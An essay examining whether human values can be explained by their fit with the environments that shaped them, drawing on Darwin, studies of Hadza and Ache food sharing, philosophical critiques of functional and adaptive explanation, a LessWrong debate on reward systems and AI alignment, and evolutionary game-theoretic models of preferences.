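# Whether human values can be explained by their fit with the environments that shaped them

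## What it means for values to fit their circumstances

People tend to value what their circumstances reward. Foragers who cannot count on the next hunt often treat sharing meat as an obligation, and farming peoples whose crops depend on coordinated work often prize obedience. Evolutionary and cultural theories explain this match as the result of selection or learning under those circumstances. Charles Darwin described an extreme case in *The Descent of Man* (1871). If people grew up under exactly the conditions of hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

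Darwin thought that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a moral sense once its intellect came near the human level, though not necessarily the human moral sense. A desire such as hunger is strong for a while but leaves only a faint memory once satisfied, whereas the social instincts are always present. An animal that can remember its past actions will therefore regret having followed a passing desire against its social instincts, and will feel that it ought to have done otherwise. Those instincts depend on how the species lives. Worker bees kill their brothers, so a worker bee with a conscience would feel guilty about sparing one.

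A *value* is a lasting disposition to want, approve of or feel bound by something, whether or not the person could put it into words. *Circumstances*, or the environment, are the physical, economic and social conditions in which someone acquires a value or acts on it. A value *fits* its circumstances when holding it helps its holders, their genes, their group or the value itself to persist in those circumstances. This definition includes several beneficiaries because theorists disagree about which one matters. In the bee case, Darwin thought that the killing served the community of bees, whereas many later biologists would look for the advantage to the bees' genes.

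### Four matches that are easily confused

Values can match four different things: the needs of survival and reproduction, a society's way of life, the values of other people, and what is really good. Only the first two involve fit in the sense just defined.

A value can suit a society's economy without helping people reproduce. Eric Alden Smith, in *Three Styles in the Evolutionary Analysis of Human Behavior*, gives the example of men who pursue status and wealth. On one evolutionary account, that pursuit led to more children in the distant past. In a society with contraception, it may suit the economy very well but lead to fewer. *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Psychology Offers a Rapprochement to Cultural Psychology* repeats with approval the much-quoted remark that genes hold culture on a very long leash, meaning that values can stray far from their effects on reproduction, but not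 indefinitely.

Whether a value fits people's circumstances is a separate question from whether they agree on it. Everyone in a community may hold the same value while it ruins them, and a value that suits a farmer may bring him into conflict with a neighboring herder. The phrase "value alignment" usually refers to agreement and is not an established name for the fit between values and circumstances. Management writers use it for employees who share their firm's values. AI researchers use it for machines whose goals agree with those of the people they serve, although some also want those goals to be good.

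Darwin's critics worried about what is really good. The religious writer Frances Power Cobbe protested that among his bees the principles of social duty would be reversed. Darwin replied that she had overlooked that bees acquired their instincts for the good of the community. His reply explains how the instincts fit the hive but doesn't answer her objection, since she could grant that the bees' killing keeps the hive going and still hold that it is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* distinguishes two senses of "morality": the judgments and feelings that people actually have, which science can try to explain, and the way people ought to live, which they have to work out by deliberation. The philosopher Sharon Street has used the difference between usefulness and truth to argue against moral truths that are independent of human attitudes.

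Another philosopher, Henry Sidgwick, objected that a superior bee would surely aspire to a milder solution of its population problem. Darwin doubted this, and pointed to human societies that had practised female infanticide. They disagreed about whether reflection can make a value less dependent on the conditions that produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves this possibility open with a comparison to mathematics, where the best explanation of why someone believes a theorem is usually the proof that convinced her. Some moral beliefs may likewise rest more on reasons than on inherited feeling. If so, fit with circumstances will explain only some values.

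### Three processes that could produce fit

Darwin doesn't explain why the women in his example became killers. They might have inherited the disposition from ancestors who lived in hives for thousands of generations, or they might have learned it growing up in one. He admitted that in many cases nobody could tell whether a social instinct came from natural selection, from experience and imitation, or from long habit. Meat sharing among foragers shows why the difference matters.

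Hunting large animals is an unreliable way to get food. *Food Sharing* (Gurven and Jaeggi, 2015) reports that Hadza hunters in Tanzania kill large game on only 4% of their excursions, while hunters in the American tropics succeed between 35% and 60% of the time. If six hunters each fail on 60% of days and pool whatever they catch, they go without only when all six fail. The probability of that is 0.6⁶, or about 4.7%, assuming that their luck is independent, which it would not be if the herds left the area. Sharing benefits the group in these circumstances, but a hunter who eats from the others' kills and hides his own does even better than one who shares. Any process that produces a value of sharing has to overcome this advantage.

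Natural selection changes the frequency of genes, normally over many generations. A heritable inclination to share will spread if it leads, on balance, to more copies of the genes behind it. This can happen when sharing helps relatives. Biologists calculate *inclusive fitness* by adding an individual's own reproduction to its effects on the reproduction of kin, weighted by how closely they are related. In the simplest version, a gene for helping spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness, which is one half for full siblings. Bees are an exception. Their males hatch from unfertilised eggs, so sisters with the same father are related by three quarters, more closely than a mother is to her daughters, but a sister is related to her brother by only one quarter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of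 Philosophy gives this as a possible reason why sterile workers evolved, and adds that the theory has come under renewed criticism.

The other route is *reciprocity*, in which one party gives now and the other gives back later. It needs people who meet repeatedly, remember who gave, and stop giving to those who never return anything. Data from the Ache of Paraguay show how hard it is to tell whether reciprocity is at work. *From Forest to Reservation* (Gurven, Hill and Kaplan 2002) counted who ate whose food on forest treks. For plant foods, honey and larvae, families who fed another family more than expected also ate more than expected of that family's food (a slope of 0.78). For meat the slope was −0.16, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Good hunters did not get their return in meat from the families they had fed, though they may have got it in some other form.

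Individual learning works within a lifetime, sometimes within days. If a hunter finds that hoarding leads to quarrels and that giving brings him help when he is ill, he may start to share and eventually come to care about sharing.

Cultural evolution is the change in the frequency of learned traits through copying, selective learning and competition between groups. It is usually slower than individual learning but faster than genetic change, because people learn from many others besides their parents and keep learning all their lives. It also overlaps with individual learning. Hadza people move frequently between camps, some of which share more than others, and Science News' *The way hunter-gatherers share food shows how cooperation evolved* reports that they adjust their willingness to share to the norm of whichever camp they are living in. Each person adjusts quickly, as in individual learning,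 but to a norm that the camp holds in common.

### Where three research traditions locate the match

Three schools of research grew out of the sociobiology of the 1970s, and each explains human behaviour mainly in terms of one of these time scales. Smith, who acknowledges that he belongs to the second school, compares the three by how each explains food exchange.

*Evolutionary psychologists* think human values fit past environments, because natural selection adapted specialised mental mechanisms to the conditions in which ancestral foragers lived, and those mechanisms have changed little since. Their best-known evidence on exchange comes from a logic puzzle. Participants see four cards and a rule of the form "if P, then Q", and must choose the cards that could reveal a violation. When the rule describes a bargain ("if you take the benefit, then you pay the cost"), about 65–80% choose correctly,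 compared with about 40% for rules on other familiar matters and 20% for unfamiliar ones. Leda Cosmides, who designed the experiments, inferred that people who exchanged food had evolved a mechanism for detecting cheats. However, most participants were college students, and her inference assumes that ancestral sharing was reciprocal, which the puzzle cannot test.

*Human behavioural ecologists* look for the match in present conditions. They assume that people carry flexible rules, such as sharing widely in one setting and with few people in another, and they study how behaviour varies with prey, group size and distance, without asking how people acquired the rules. They therefore expect people to be well adapted to most present conditions. They disagree about what sharing is for. Hawkes (1993), in *Why Hunter-Gatherers Work*, argued that data on the !Kung of southern Africa, the Ache and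 the Hadza do not support the view that meat sharing is insurance, and proposed that hunters give because refusing would leave them worse off.

Theorists of *cultural evolution*, whose approach Smith calls dual inheritance theory, think the match is between people's circumstances and the practices they pass on. Sharing may be common in a camp because newcomers copy the majority, and this conformity can keep neighbouring groups different even when people move between them. Copying usually benefits the copier by saving him the trouble of finding out for himself. It can also spread a practice that lowers reproduction, for instance when people imitate those whose success leaves little time for children.

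The schools differ most clearly in what they expect when conditions change. If a hunting people takes up farming, an evolutionary psychologist expects the old feelings about sharing to survive for thousands of years, whether or not they still help. A behavioural ecologist expects how people share to change within years, and a cultural evolutionist expects it to lag as long as the young keep learning from people with the old habits.

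The Ache come close to being such a case. The northern Ache settled at a mission in 1978, and some of them founded a farming village in 1980. Gurven and colleagues compared forest treks of the early 1980s, when meat supplied about 78% of calories, with village life in 1998, when crops supplied about 80%. Families gave away 80% of the food they acquired on the treks and 87% in the village. But each item reached a smaller share of the other families in the village, 9% compared with 41% on a trek. A third of the family-to-family links in the village carried no food during four months, compared with 3.4% on treks that lasted two weeks at most.

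Behavioural ecologists can point to the narrower circle of sharing in the village, which took less than twenty years to appear. The circle is narrower partly because the village had more families, since an average item went to 2.6 other families in the forest and 2.1 in the village. Villagers also gave away 78% of their crops, although everyone had land and could harvest as needed, which is hard to explain if sharing is simply insurance. Evolutionary psychologists and cultural evolutionists would both expect sharing to persist, the former because of an old sharing psychology and the latter because of an old custom. Yet customs were changing too. Hunters had once refused to eat from their own kills for fear of losing their skill, but they no longer always refused. The forest treks are also an imperfect baseline, because the people who go on them are not representative of the whole population,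 according to *Why Do Foragers Share* (Gurven et al., 2004).

Separating the inherited feeling from the inherited custom would require comparing peoples with different traditions of sharing who took up the same kind of farming. If their sharing stayed different, custom would be the better explanation. Critics could call a theory consistent with either result tautological, on the grounds that it counts whatever people do as a fit.

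Comparison across societies gives some support to explanations based on cultural history. In *Quantifying the relationship between food sharing practices and socio-ecological variables*, Ahedo, Caro and colleagues (2019) examined 22 small-scale societies in the Americas and Siberia and found that ecology, geography and economy could not by themselves account for the differences in how they shared food. I would not lean on this too heavily, because the sample is small and, for some societies, the data on sharing were recorded generations apart from the data on environment and economy. For the Inupiat of Barrow, Alaska, the sharing practices date from 1970–2000 and the environmental and economic data from about 1880. Such gaps could hide a real connection between how people shared food and the conditions they lived in.

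Many old adaptations may still work in modern conditions. *Darwin in Mind* points out that the human population has grown enormously over the past ten thousand years or so, which would be strange if people were badly suited to the environments they had built. Smith suggests that each school may be right about different behaviour. The two explanations cannot both hold for the same behaviour, but taste in food might be a relic that no longer helps, while the size of the group people share with might be the best response to present conditions.

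### Feelings and their functions

The schools disagree partly because they are answering different questions. The *proximate* cause of an action is whatever moves the person at the time, such as pity, pride or fear of a public row. The *ultimate* cause is why such feelings are common, such as the advantage they gave to those who had them. Darwin drew the distinction with hunger. Animals eat because they are hungry and enjoy food, and they have hunger and enjoyment because these induced their ancestors to eat. A hunter who gives meat to his sister's children out of affection is not calculating relatedness, and his affection is no less real if kin selection explains it.

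*What is a human universal* describes thoughts and feelings as themselves "invisible" to natural selection, which acts on them only through behaviour. Quite different feelings could therefore serve the same evolutionary function if they led people to share meat in the same way, so an observer cannot tell from the function of sharing which value motivates it.

Research on the Hadza shows how much people's stated reasons for sharing can differ from what keeps sharing equal. In *Why hunt?* (2022), Stibbard-Hawkes, Smith and Apicella asked 110 Hadza why they forage and share. The most important motives for men and women alike were showing skill, sharing with others and providing for the family, while complaints and requests from other people ranked very low. In a later game with tokens that stood for food, Hadza players rarely divided equally when they could keep more, and many took everything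 (Washington State University, *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers*). Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes, who worked on both studies, told PsyPost that Hadza food sharing is very egalitarian, and that people secure this equality by pressing others to share (*Self-interest, not spontaneous generosity, drives equality among Hadza hunter-gatherers*).

The pressure that he thinks drives the sharing is close to the motive that the Hadza ranked near the bottom. They may have named the motives they admire rather than the ones they act on. Or the demands may be so regular that meeting them no longer feels like giving in. A game with tokens may also leave out much of what makes meat worth giving. In each case, sharing suits a life of uncertain hunting, but the value that sustains it could be generosity, pride in skill or a wish to be left in peace.

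## Whether fit explains the match or only restates it

Saying that the Hadza share meat because foragers come to value whatever foraging requires can be circular. If the only evidence that they value sharing is that they share, and the only evidence that foraging requires sharing is that foragers do it, the explanation just restates the behaviour. It would have worked equally well if the Hadza hoarded meat instead. Critics have called evolutionary theory empty in this way since the nineteenth century, and the accusation has come up again in a debate about AI.

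### The charge of tautology

In October 2023, Noosphere89 posted *Arguments for optimism on AI Alignment* on the online forum LessWrong. Noosphere89 argued, in part, that human brains already solve a problem similar to AI alignment. People inherit a reward system, a set of circuits that reinforce some behaviour and discourage other behaviour. This system gives nearly everyone empathy for friends, parental feeling and a desire for revenge. Noosphere89 claimed that people had "generalized correctly" to these values and had not simply learned to trick their reward systems. Engineers could then hope to instil values in a machine by similar means.

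A commenter objected that this was a tautology: "Humans trick their reward systems as much as humans trick their reward systems." If people had found ways to trick their reward systems, observers would infer human values from everything people did, including the tricks, and would again conclude that the values had come out right. Pointing to drug addicts doesn't help, because an optimist can answer that most people aren't addicts, and that what most people do determines what counts as a human value.

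The critic sorted traits by how common and how good they are. Empathy is common and good, so optimists count it as a success. Psychopathy is bad but rare, so they take its rarity as a sign that the process mostly works. Boundless compassion is good but rare, and they can call it an ideal that the process never had to produce. Selfishness and laziness are common but only mildly bad, so they pass as ordinary human values. Only a trait that was both common and terrible would count as a failure, and a society full of such behaviour wouldn't last long enough for anyone to observe it.

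Noosphere89 conceded that the original wording was circular and offered a causal account instead. Genes supply a weak initial bias, the reward system evaluates behaviour, and a learning process like those that train artificial neural networks adjusts the brain. By about the age of 25, the person holds the values the system rewards. Noosphere89 said this account depended on the reward system changing the brain, and would fail if the reward system were removed from it or such learning were shown to be ineffective. The evidence for the account came from neuroscience and machine learning as well as from behaviour, so it did not rest only on the behaviour it was meant to explain.

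The critic still objected that we know some system tends to produce empathy, but not that empathy was its target. If a magician looks at the card you picked and only then says it was the one he wanted, there is no trick to explain. The critic also doubted that anything inside a person could contain the whole target. Where people's surroundings reliably push them towards some behaviour, genes that also encoded it would gain no advantage.

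Noosphere89 is right that a causal account isn't a tautology, because it can be false. But it explains how people come to behave as they do, and the disputed claim was that their values match what the reward system was set up to produce. To support that claim, researchers would have to find out what the system rewards without looking at what adults value. They might identify the sensations that activate it in infants, predict which values children would acquire in unusual surroundings, and then check. In machine learning experiments, the reward is known independently because engineers write it before training begins. These experiments show what a known reward can do to an artificial learner, but not what the human reward is. Another commenter guessed that the part concerned with compassion and norms would take perhaps hundreds of lines of code, and added that nobody knows what they are. *Humans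 can be assigned any values whatsoever* treats what a person would do in every situation as all that anyone could ever observe, so even complete knowledge of the brain might not settle the matter.

However, the charge doesn't defeat every explanation by fit. Noosphere89 imagined an anthropologist 100,000 years ago who understood the reward system and correctly predicted that people would value their children and their friends. The critic replied that the anthropologist would get such predictions right mainly by asking what helps people keep or increase their influence. If so, someone could predict values from circumstances without looking at the values first, which would be impossible if the match between them were true by definition. The critic also listed things that could have turned out differently, including how much people vary, how they behave in unusual situations and how much outside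 enforcement good behaviour needs. Someone can use facts like these to explain values by fit without supposing that anything aimed at the result.

### Survival and the chance of surviving

Herbert Spencer coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" in 1864, and Darwin later adopted it. If "the fittest" means those who survive, the phrase means only that survivors survive. Susan Mills and John Beatty answered this objection in *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* (1979). They defined fitness as a propensity, or probabilistic tendency, to leave offspring in a given environment. A lump of sugar is soluble even if it never dissolves, and an organism can likewise be fit even if it leaves no offspring. If lightning kills one of two identical twins and only the other has children, the twins were still equally fit.

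The fitter of two groups can end up with fewer survivors. Suppose that four foragers value thrift and store food, and each has a 50% chance of surviving a hard winter. Four others store nothing and have a 40% chance each. If every survivor has four children, the expected number of children is 2.0 for a thrifty forager and 1.6 for one of the others. If each forager's survival is independent of the rest, there is about a 26% probability that fewer of the thrifty foragers survive, and another 26% probability of a tie, so the thrifty group has more survivors less than half the time. With 400 foragers of each kind, the probability that fewer of the thrifty ones survive falls to about 0.2%. The claim that the fitter kind will probably increase in a large population is therefore a prediction that could prove false.

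This reply shows that the theory need not be circular, but it doesn't supply an explanation by itself. *Fitness as a Function* objects that a propensity to dissolve hardly explains dissolving, and at best points to an explanation. Chemists explain why sugar dissolves by describing how water molecules attract sugar molecules. Similarly, the 50% figure explains little unless someone can derive it from how long the winter lasts, how much food is stored and how much a body needs. If a researcher estimates the foragers' chances by counting how many survived, the explanation is circular again.

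Time is also a difficulty, because a theorist who is free to choose the time span after the fact can make either of two values look fitter. Suppose that people who value steady work have two children each in every generation, while those who value risk have one in a bad generation and three in a good one. If good and bad generations are equally likely, both kinds have two children on average. After one good and one bad generation, though, each steady worker has four grandchildren and each risk-taker has three. The risk-takers' average across all four sequences is still four (1, 3, 3 and 9), but one lucky sequence accounts for most of it, and over many generations the steady workers will almost always be more numerous. Mills, by then writing as Susan Finsen, and Beatty criticised their own simple definition ten years after proposing it, partly because it covered only one generation.

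Values that spread by copying raise the same problems. Saying that a value is common because learners find it attractive explains nothing if "attractive" only means that they copy it often. The explanation becomes informative if, for example, learners copy successful hunters, who happen to hold the value.

### Explaining a value by its benefits

Anthropologists and sociologists have often explained customs by the needs they serve. The philosopher Carl Hempel criticised the reasoning behind such explanations in *The Logic of Functional Analysis* (1959). Applied to meat sharing, that reasoning would go like this: The camp is getting by. It can get by only if families eat on days when their own hunters fail. If people felt bound to share, families would eat on those days. Therefore, people feel bound to share.

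The conclusion doesn't follow. A moving car must have a source of power, but it needn't be a petrol engine, because the car may be electric. Families could likewise dry their meat, trade with neighbours or rely more on plants. Hempel called such alternatives functional equivalents, as an artificial pump is to a heart. The argument shows only that the camp has some way of feeding people on bad days. Even this assumes that the camp is getting by, because groups don't always get what they need, and some starve. The historian Ian Morris's maxim that each age gets the thought it needs is open to both objections. Hempel allowed that functional explanations would work better for systems known to regulate themselves, as the body does when it keeps its temperature steady.

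G. A. Cohen defended functional explanation in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), where he needed it to explain how economic institutions could exist because of their effects on production. Effects come after causes, so the benefits of sharing can't have produced it. Cohen's solution was to cite a fact that holds beforehand. Before the camp's members take up sharing, it is already true that they would eat more reliably if they did, and this fact leads them to take it up. Cohen called generalisations of the form "if E would bring about F, then E occurs" consequence laws. Researchers could support one by finding that sharing tends to appear where it would help and not where it wouldn't, even if they did not know why. He thought naturalists before Darwin had good reason to believe that useful organs existed because they were useful, although the naturalists had the wrong mechanism or none.

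Jon Elster thought this asked too little. In *Explaining Technical Change* (1983) he held that a practice is explained by its function for a group only if it meets five conditions. The practice must have the effect in question, and the effect must benefit the group. The people who produce the effect must not intend it, and those who benefit must not recognise where it comes from. The effect must also keep the practice going by a causal feedback loop that runs through the group. He complained that social scientists often showed that a practice was beneficial but only assumed that the feedback loop existed.

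Large game shows why the loop matters. Big animals are hard to kill, so hunters often come home with nothing, and pooling meat would help their families. Big animals are also hard to hide, so a successful hunter finds it difficult to refuse neighbours who ask for meat. Sharing could therefore occur exactly where pooling helps, as Cohen's law requires, even if the benefit of pooling did not cause it. A researcher who knew only that sharing and its usefulness went together would then wrongly conclude that the usefulness explained the sharing. Researchers can test that explanation by looking for the feedback. Camps that share might lose fewer families in lean months, attract more newcomers and so raise more children who take sharing for granted, and each of these steps can be checked.

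Cohen was right that we can have good evidence for a functional connection before we know its mechanism. A biologist who had bred a thousand generations of flies in controlled conditions could make a strong case for one without knowing any genetics. But people who study human values usually have only a few dozen societies to compare, and these differ in many ways at once, so in practice they need Elster's feedback loop to rule out a common cause. His requirement that people don't recognise the benefit is less useful here. Hunters may know that sharing protects them, and a theory of values should cover such cases even if it calls them something else.

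### Untested stories

A mechanism can be just as speculative as the benefit it is supposed to provide. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused biologists of settling for plausible stories. One of their examples was David Barash's study of something like jealousy in bluebirds. Barash placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs while the resident male was foraging, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked both the dummy and their mates before the eggs were laid, but attacked much less afterwards. Barash concluded that males guard against raising another male's young, a danger that has passed once the eggs are laid.

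Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the male might have learned that the dummy was not real. Barash could have tested this by showing it to some males for the first time after the eggs were laid. When other researchers ran a similar experiment on a related species, they found no sign of the behaviour Barash described. His explanation proposed a clear benefit and a believable mechanism, but he had not done the experiment that could have distinguished it from a simpler one.

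Gould and Lewontin also argued that some traits have no function of their own. They compared such traits to spandrels, the tapering spaces left where rounded arches meet beneath a dome. The spandrels of St Mark's in Venice hold mosaics so well designed that a visitor might think the architect had put in the arches for the sake of the pictures. A sense of duty to the dead could likewise be a by-product of attachments that were useful while the other person was alive. It would then be a mistake to explain the duty by its benefits, though people might later find uses for it, as the mosaicists did for the spandrels.

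Gould and Lewontin also complained that biologists whose adaptive story fails tend to replace it with another. This complaint is fair when the new story doesn't change what they expect to see. But researchers in any field replace failed hypotheses with new ones of the same general kind, and there is nothing wrong with that as long as the new one could also fail. When Kristen Hawkes proposed that hunters give meat because refusing would leave them worse off, she changed what researchers should expect to see. If the insurance theory is right, generous hunters should get food back. If Hawkes is right, they may get nothing back, but they should share less when they can eat or hide their catch unobserved.

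### Whose values selection explains

Even a well-tested explanation by selection may not explain why a particular person holds a value. Elliott Sober illustrated this in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) with a classroom that admits only children who read at a certain level. The rule explains why everyone in the room reads at that level, but not why Sam, one of the children, does. The rule didn't teach him to read, so we would have to look at his own history. Sober thought that natural selection similarly explains why most members of a population have a trait, while each member has it because of inheritance and development.

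Karen Neander replied that this underrates what selection does when it acts repeatedly. Suppose an inherited disposition to share requires two genetic changes, and the second arises by mutation in one birth in a thousand. If only one parent in a thousand carries and passes on the first change, about one birth in a million will have both. If selection has already spread the first change to everyone, one birth in a thousand will have both. Selection has then helped to create the combination as well as preserve it. Sober answered that this still explains only why the population came to contain such individuals, not why any given individual is one of them. If selection had gone differently, different parents would have met and had different children.

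Their disagreement matters less for learned values, because Sam would still have existed if his neighbours had taught him something else. If his camp prizes sharing because camps that didn't share broke up, then the selection of camps is part of why Sam prizes it. Sober's restriction is harder to escape for inherited dispositions, because Sam would not have existed if his ancestors had died out, and a theory of why parental love is universal may reveal very little about why one mother loves her son more than another loves hers.

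### Other ways for values and circumstances to match

The theories considered so far explain values by circumstances, but values can also shape circumstances. Biologists call it *niche construction* when organisms change their environment in ways that affect their own later evolution, as beavers do by building dams. People who already prize obedience may find it easier to dig and maintain long irrigation canals. Centuries later, a visitor might see an obedient people living by canals that need coordinated work and conclude that the canals had made them obedient. To tell the difference, historians need to know whether the obedience or the canals came first. Often both accounts will be partly true, because once the canals exist they may reward obedience and make it more common. *Darwin in Mind* relies on this two-way influence when it argues that people suit the environments they have built.

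People can also move to places that suit them. If generous people move to generous camps, their values will fit the camp's customs even though nobody's values have changed. Researchers can tell this apart from learning by following the same people from one camp to another. Among the Hadza, people's willingness to share changed with the camp they were living in, as we would expect if they had adapted to it. If they had only moved to camps that suited them, generous people would have stayed equally generous wherever they lived.

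Reasoning could also make a value fit its environment. Farmers who share a canal may work out that it will run dry unless they take turns. They may then agree on a rota and in time come to feel guilty about taking water out of turn. Their value would fit the water supply because they understood how the supply worked. If so, news of a second canal should be enough to make them reconsider the rota, before anyone has suffered from keeping it or copied a more successful neighbour. A value that came from imitation would be slower to respond, and the people who held it might not know what it was for.

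Sometimes a value seems to fit an environment only because the person judging the fit already holds that value. A farming people may say that obedience suits their way of life because they already think an orderly household is part of living well. They are then using the value to measure its own usefulness. The LessWrong critic suspected something similar of whole societies, in which any common behaviour that does no great harm gradually comes to seem normal and then acceptable. (Arguments about whether values are correct can be circular in much the same way.) Researchers can avoid this circularity by choosing the benefit beforehand, such as calories, surviving children or the number of years a group lasts, and measuring it without asking whether people approve.

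Coincidence can also look like fit. A researcher who compares twenty values with twenty features of the environment tests 400 pairs. Even if no value is related to any feature, about twenty pairs will pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

### Four tests

An explanation of a value by its fit has to avoid all of these failures. The tautology exchange and the puzzle about fitness show that it needs separate evidence for the value and for the circumstances. Elster's argument shows that it needs a causal route between them. The possibility of functional equivalents, common causes and reversed influence means that it must predict what would happen under other conditions, and Gould and Lewontin's example means that its supporters have to say what result would make them give it up. A fit explanation should therefore supply:

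1. independent measures of the value and of the circumstances;
2. a mechanism that connects them;
3. a prediction about different circumstances;
4. a finding that would count against it.

"Foragers value sharing meat because sharing suits the foraging life" fails all four. It doesn't specify how to measure the value or the way of life, or how one leads to the other. It would also fit either outcome if foragers took up farming, since one could say that sharing no longer suited them if they stopped, or that it suited farming too if they continued.

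A more specific explanation of the same value is that people come to feel bound to share meat because families who feed others receive food when their own hunters fail, and children learn to prize what brings this help. Researchers can measure the risk by counting the days on which each hunter comes home with nothing. They must measure the feeling of obligation separately, such as by whether people disapprove of hoarding or share when nobody is there to demand it. Sharing in camp is not enough to show that feeling, since in the Hadza token game people who live by very equal sharing often kept most of the tokens when they could. Researchers can also observe both parts of the mechanism, the return of food and the children's learning. The explanation predicts that the sense of obligation will weaken for foods that anyone can get at will, and for families who acquire a freezer or a regular wage.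 Finding that generous families got no more help than stingy ones would count against the explanation.

Data from the Ache count against the explanation that people feel obliged to share food because givers get food back when they need it. On forest treks, families who gave another family more meat got no more meat back from it, and villagers later gave away most of their crops although their neighbours had crops of their own. These data record behaviour, not how strongly people felt obliged. Defenders of the explanation could suggest that good hunters are repaid in another form, such as care when they are ill. They would then have to specify that form and measure it both in families who give little meat and in those who give a lot.

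## Mathematical models of how selection produces values

Anyone who explains meat sharing by the help it brings must say how much help is enough for sharing to spread. Theorists work this out with models in which they make assumptions about who meets whom, what each person can do and how this affects the number of offspring or imitators that person has, and deduce which values will become common.

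### Selection on preferences

In the simplest evolutionary models, each individual inherits a fixed way of behaving. But people usually look at a situation and choose what to do. The economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari therefore proposed what became known as the *indirect evolutionary approach* (1992). In this approach, individuals inherit preferences, which determine how they behave. Their fitness depends on their own behaviour and that of the people they meet, and preferences that lead to higher fitness become more common. A preference is *evolutionarily stable* if, once nearly everyone has it, the holders of any rare alternative have lower fitness.

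The preference that selection favours need not be a desire to maximise one's own fitness. Alger (2023), *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, gives a counterexample in which two people fish in the same lake. A person who fishes with effort *x* while the other fishes with effort *y* has a fitness of (10 − *y*/2)*x* − *x*². The more one person fishes, the less the other gets from each unit of effort. If both care only about their own fitness, each puts in an effort of 4 and gets a fitness of 16.

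Suppose a spiteful newcomer arrives who counts half of the other person's fitness as a loss to himself. If each can see what the other wants, the newcomer fishes harder, at 4.52, and the other person cuts back to 3.87 because fishing has become less worthwhile. The newcomer gets about 16.02 and the other about 14.98. While spiteful people are rare, they nearly always meet ordinary people, so they do slightly better than the 16 that ordinary people get from one another, and spite spreads.

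If people can't see each other's preferences, the same spite is a handicap because it no longer makes others fish less. The other person expects an ordinary partner and keeps fishing at 4, while the newcomer's spite leads him to fish at 4.5, which gives him only 15.75.

Among preferences that put a fixed weight on the other person's fitness, the stable weight in this game is −0.2, a mild spite. Once everyone has it, nobody with a different weight can do better, and in that sense the value fits its circumstances. But each person gets about 15.6, which is less than if they had all remained selfish.

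The result changes when one person's effort makes another's more productive. Visible generosity then encourages the partner to work harder, and the stable weight is positive. Alger suggests that Arctic whale hunting was like this, whereas in farming extra work by one person lowered the return to another's. If so, whalers should have become more generous to their relatives than farmers did. Her description of farming is open to doubt, because a canal that farmers dig together is useless until it is finished, so each person's work makes the others' more valuable. To test the prediction, researchers would have to measure how one person's work affects the return to another's before they looked at how generous people were.

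### How much others can see

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied the visibility of preferences more generally in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). They considered every possible preference in games with a limited number of actions, and paired people at random. When everyone can see each other's preferences, only efficient outcomes, meaning those that give the pair the most fitness, can survive. When nobody can see them, self-interested behaviour is stable.

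The mildly spiteful fishers can see each other's preferences and still fish too much. This result differs from that of Dekel and his colleagues because the two models allow different preferences. Dekel and his colleagues allow a preference whose holders act like the majority when they meet the majority, but cooperate with each other. At the lake, two people with this preference would each fish at 3.33 and get 16.67. They would lose nothing when they met the spiteful majority and gain when they met each other, so they would spread. Alger's fishers couldn't have such a preference because she considered only fixed weights on the other person's fitness. She acknowledges that theorists have no obvious way to decide which preferences to include, and hopes that neurobiology will narrow the choice.

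People in real communities know only some of each other's values. Dekel and his colleagues found that even a small chance of seeing a partner's preferences perfectly could destabilise some outcomes that would be stable if preferences were hidden. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, considered the case where people receive clues that reveal almost nothing. Every outcome in which each person would lose by changing course alone then remains stable, however often people receive such clues. The reliability of the clues therefore matters as well as their frequency. Members of a small camp who have watched each other for years may be able to sustain values that would be a handicap among strangers, even strangers who constantly guess at each other's character.

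### Homo moralis

Alger and the economist Jörgen Weibull found that a kind of morality can spread even when preferences are hidden, if people tend to meet others like themselves. In *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013), they describe a person whose utility is

(1 − *k*)·π(*x*, *y*) + *k*·π(*x*, *x*).

Utility here is a number that is higher for options the person prefers. π(*x*, *y*) is the fitness payoff to someone who does *x* when the other person does *y*. The second term, π(*x*, *x*), is the payoff he would get if the other person also did *x*. The weight *k* is how much importance he gives to the question "what if everyone did this?", which Alger and Weibull compare to Kant's categorical imperative. When *k* is 0 he is purely selfish, and when *k* is 1 he considers only what would happen if everyone acted as he does.

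Suppose two people each decide whether to help the other, and helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other person's by 3. Helping changes the first term of a person's utility by −(1 − *k*), because it lowers his payoff by 1 whatever the other person does. It changes the second term by 2*k*, because he would get 2 if both helped and nothing if neither did. The total change is 3*k* − 1, so he helps only if *k* is greater than 1/3.

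Whether such people spread depends on the *degree of assortment*, *r*, which is how much more likely someone is to meet a person with a given preference if he has it himself than if he doesn't. At *r* = 0 people meet at random, and at *r* = 1 they meet only their own kind. Suppose a rare person who never helps enters a population of helpers, who each get 2. If *r* is 0.5, he meets another non-helper half the time and gets 0, and meets a helper the other half and gets 3. He averages 1.5, so he does worse than the helpers. If *r* is 0.2, he meets a helper 80% of the time and averages 2.4, so he does better. The same calculation works for a rare helper among people who never help, who each get 0.

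| Assortment | Rare non-helper among helpers (who get 2) | Rare helper among non-helpers (who get 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | −0.4 |

Helping therefore wins at an assortment of 0.5 and loses at 0.2. The threshold is *r* = 1/3, as in the rule for helping kin, *rb* > *c*. Alger and Weibull proved more generally that when preferences are hidden, under fairly mild conditions, a population with *k* equal to *r* can resist any rare preference that would make its holders act differently.

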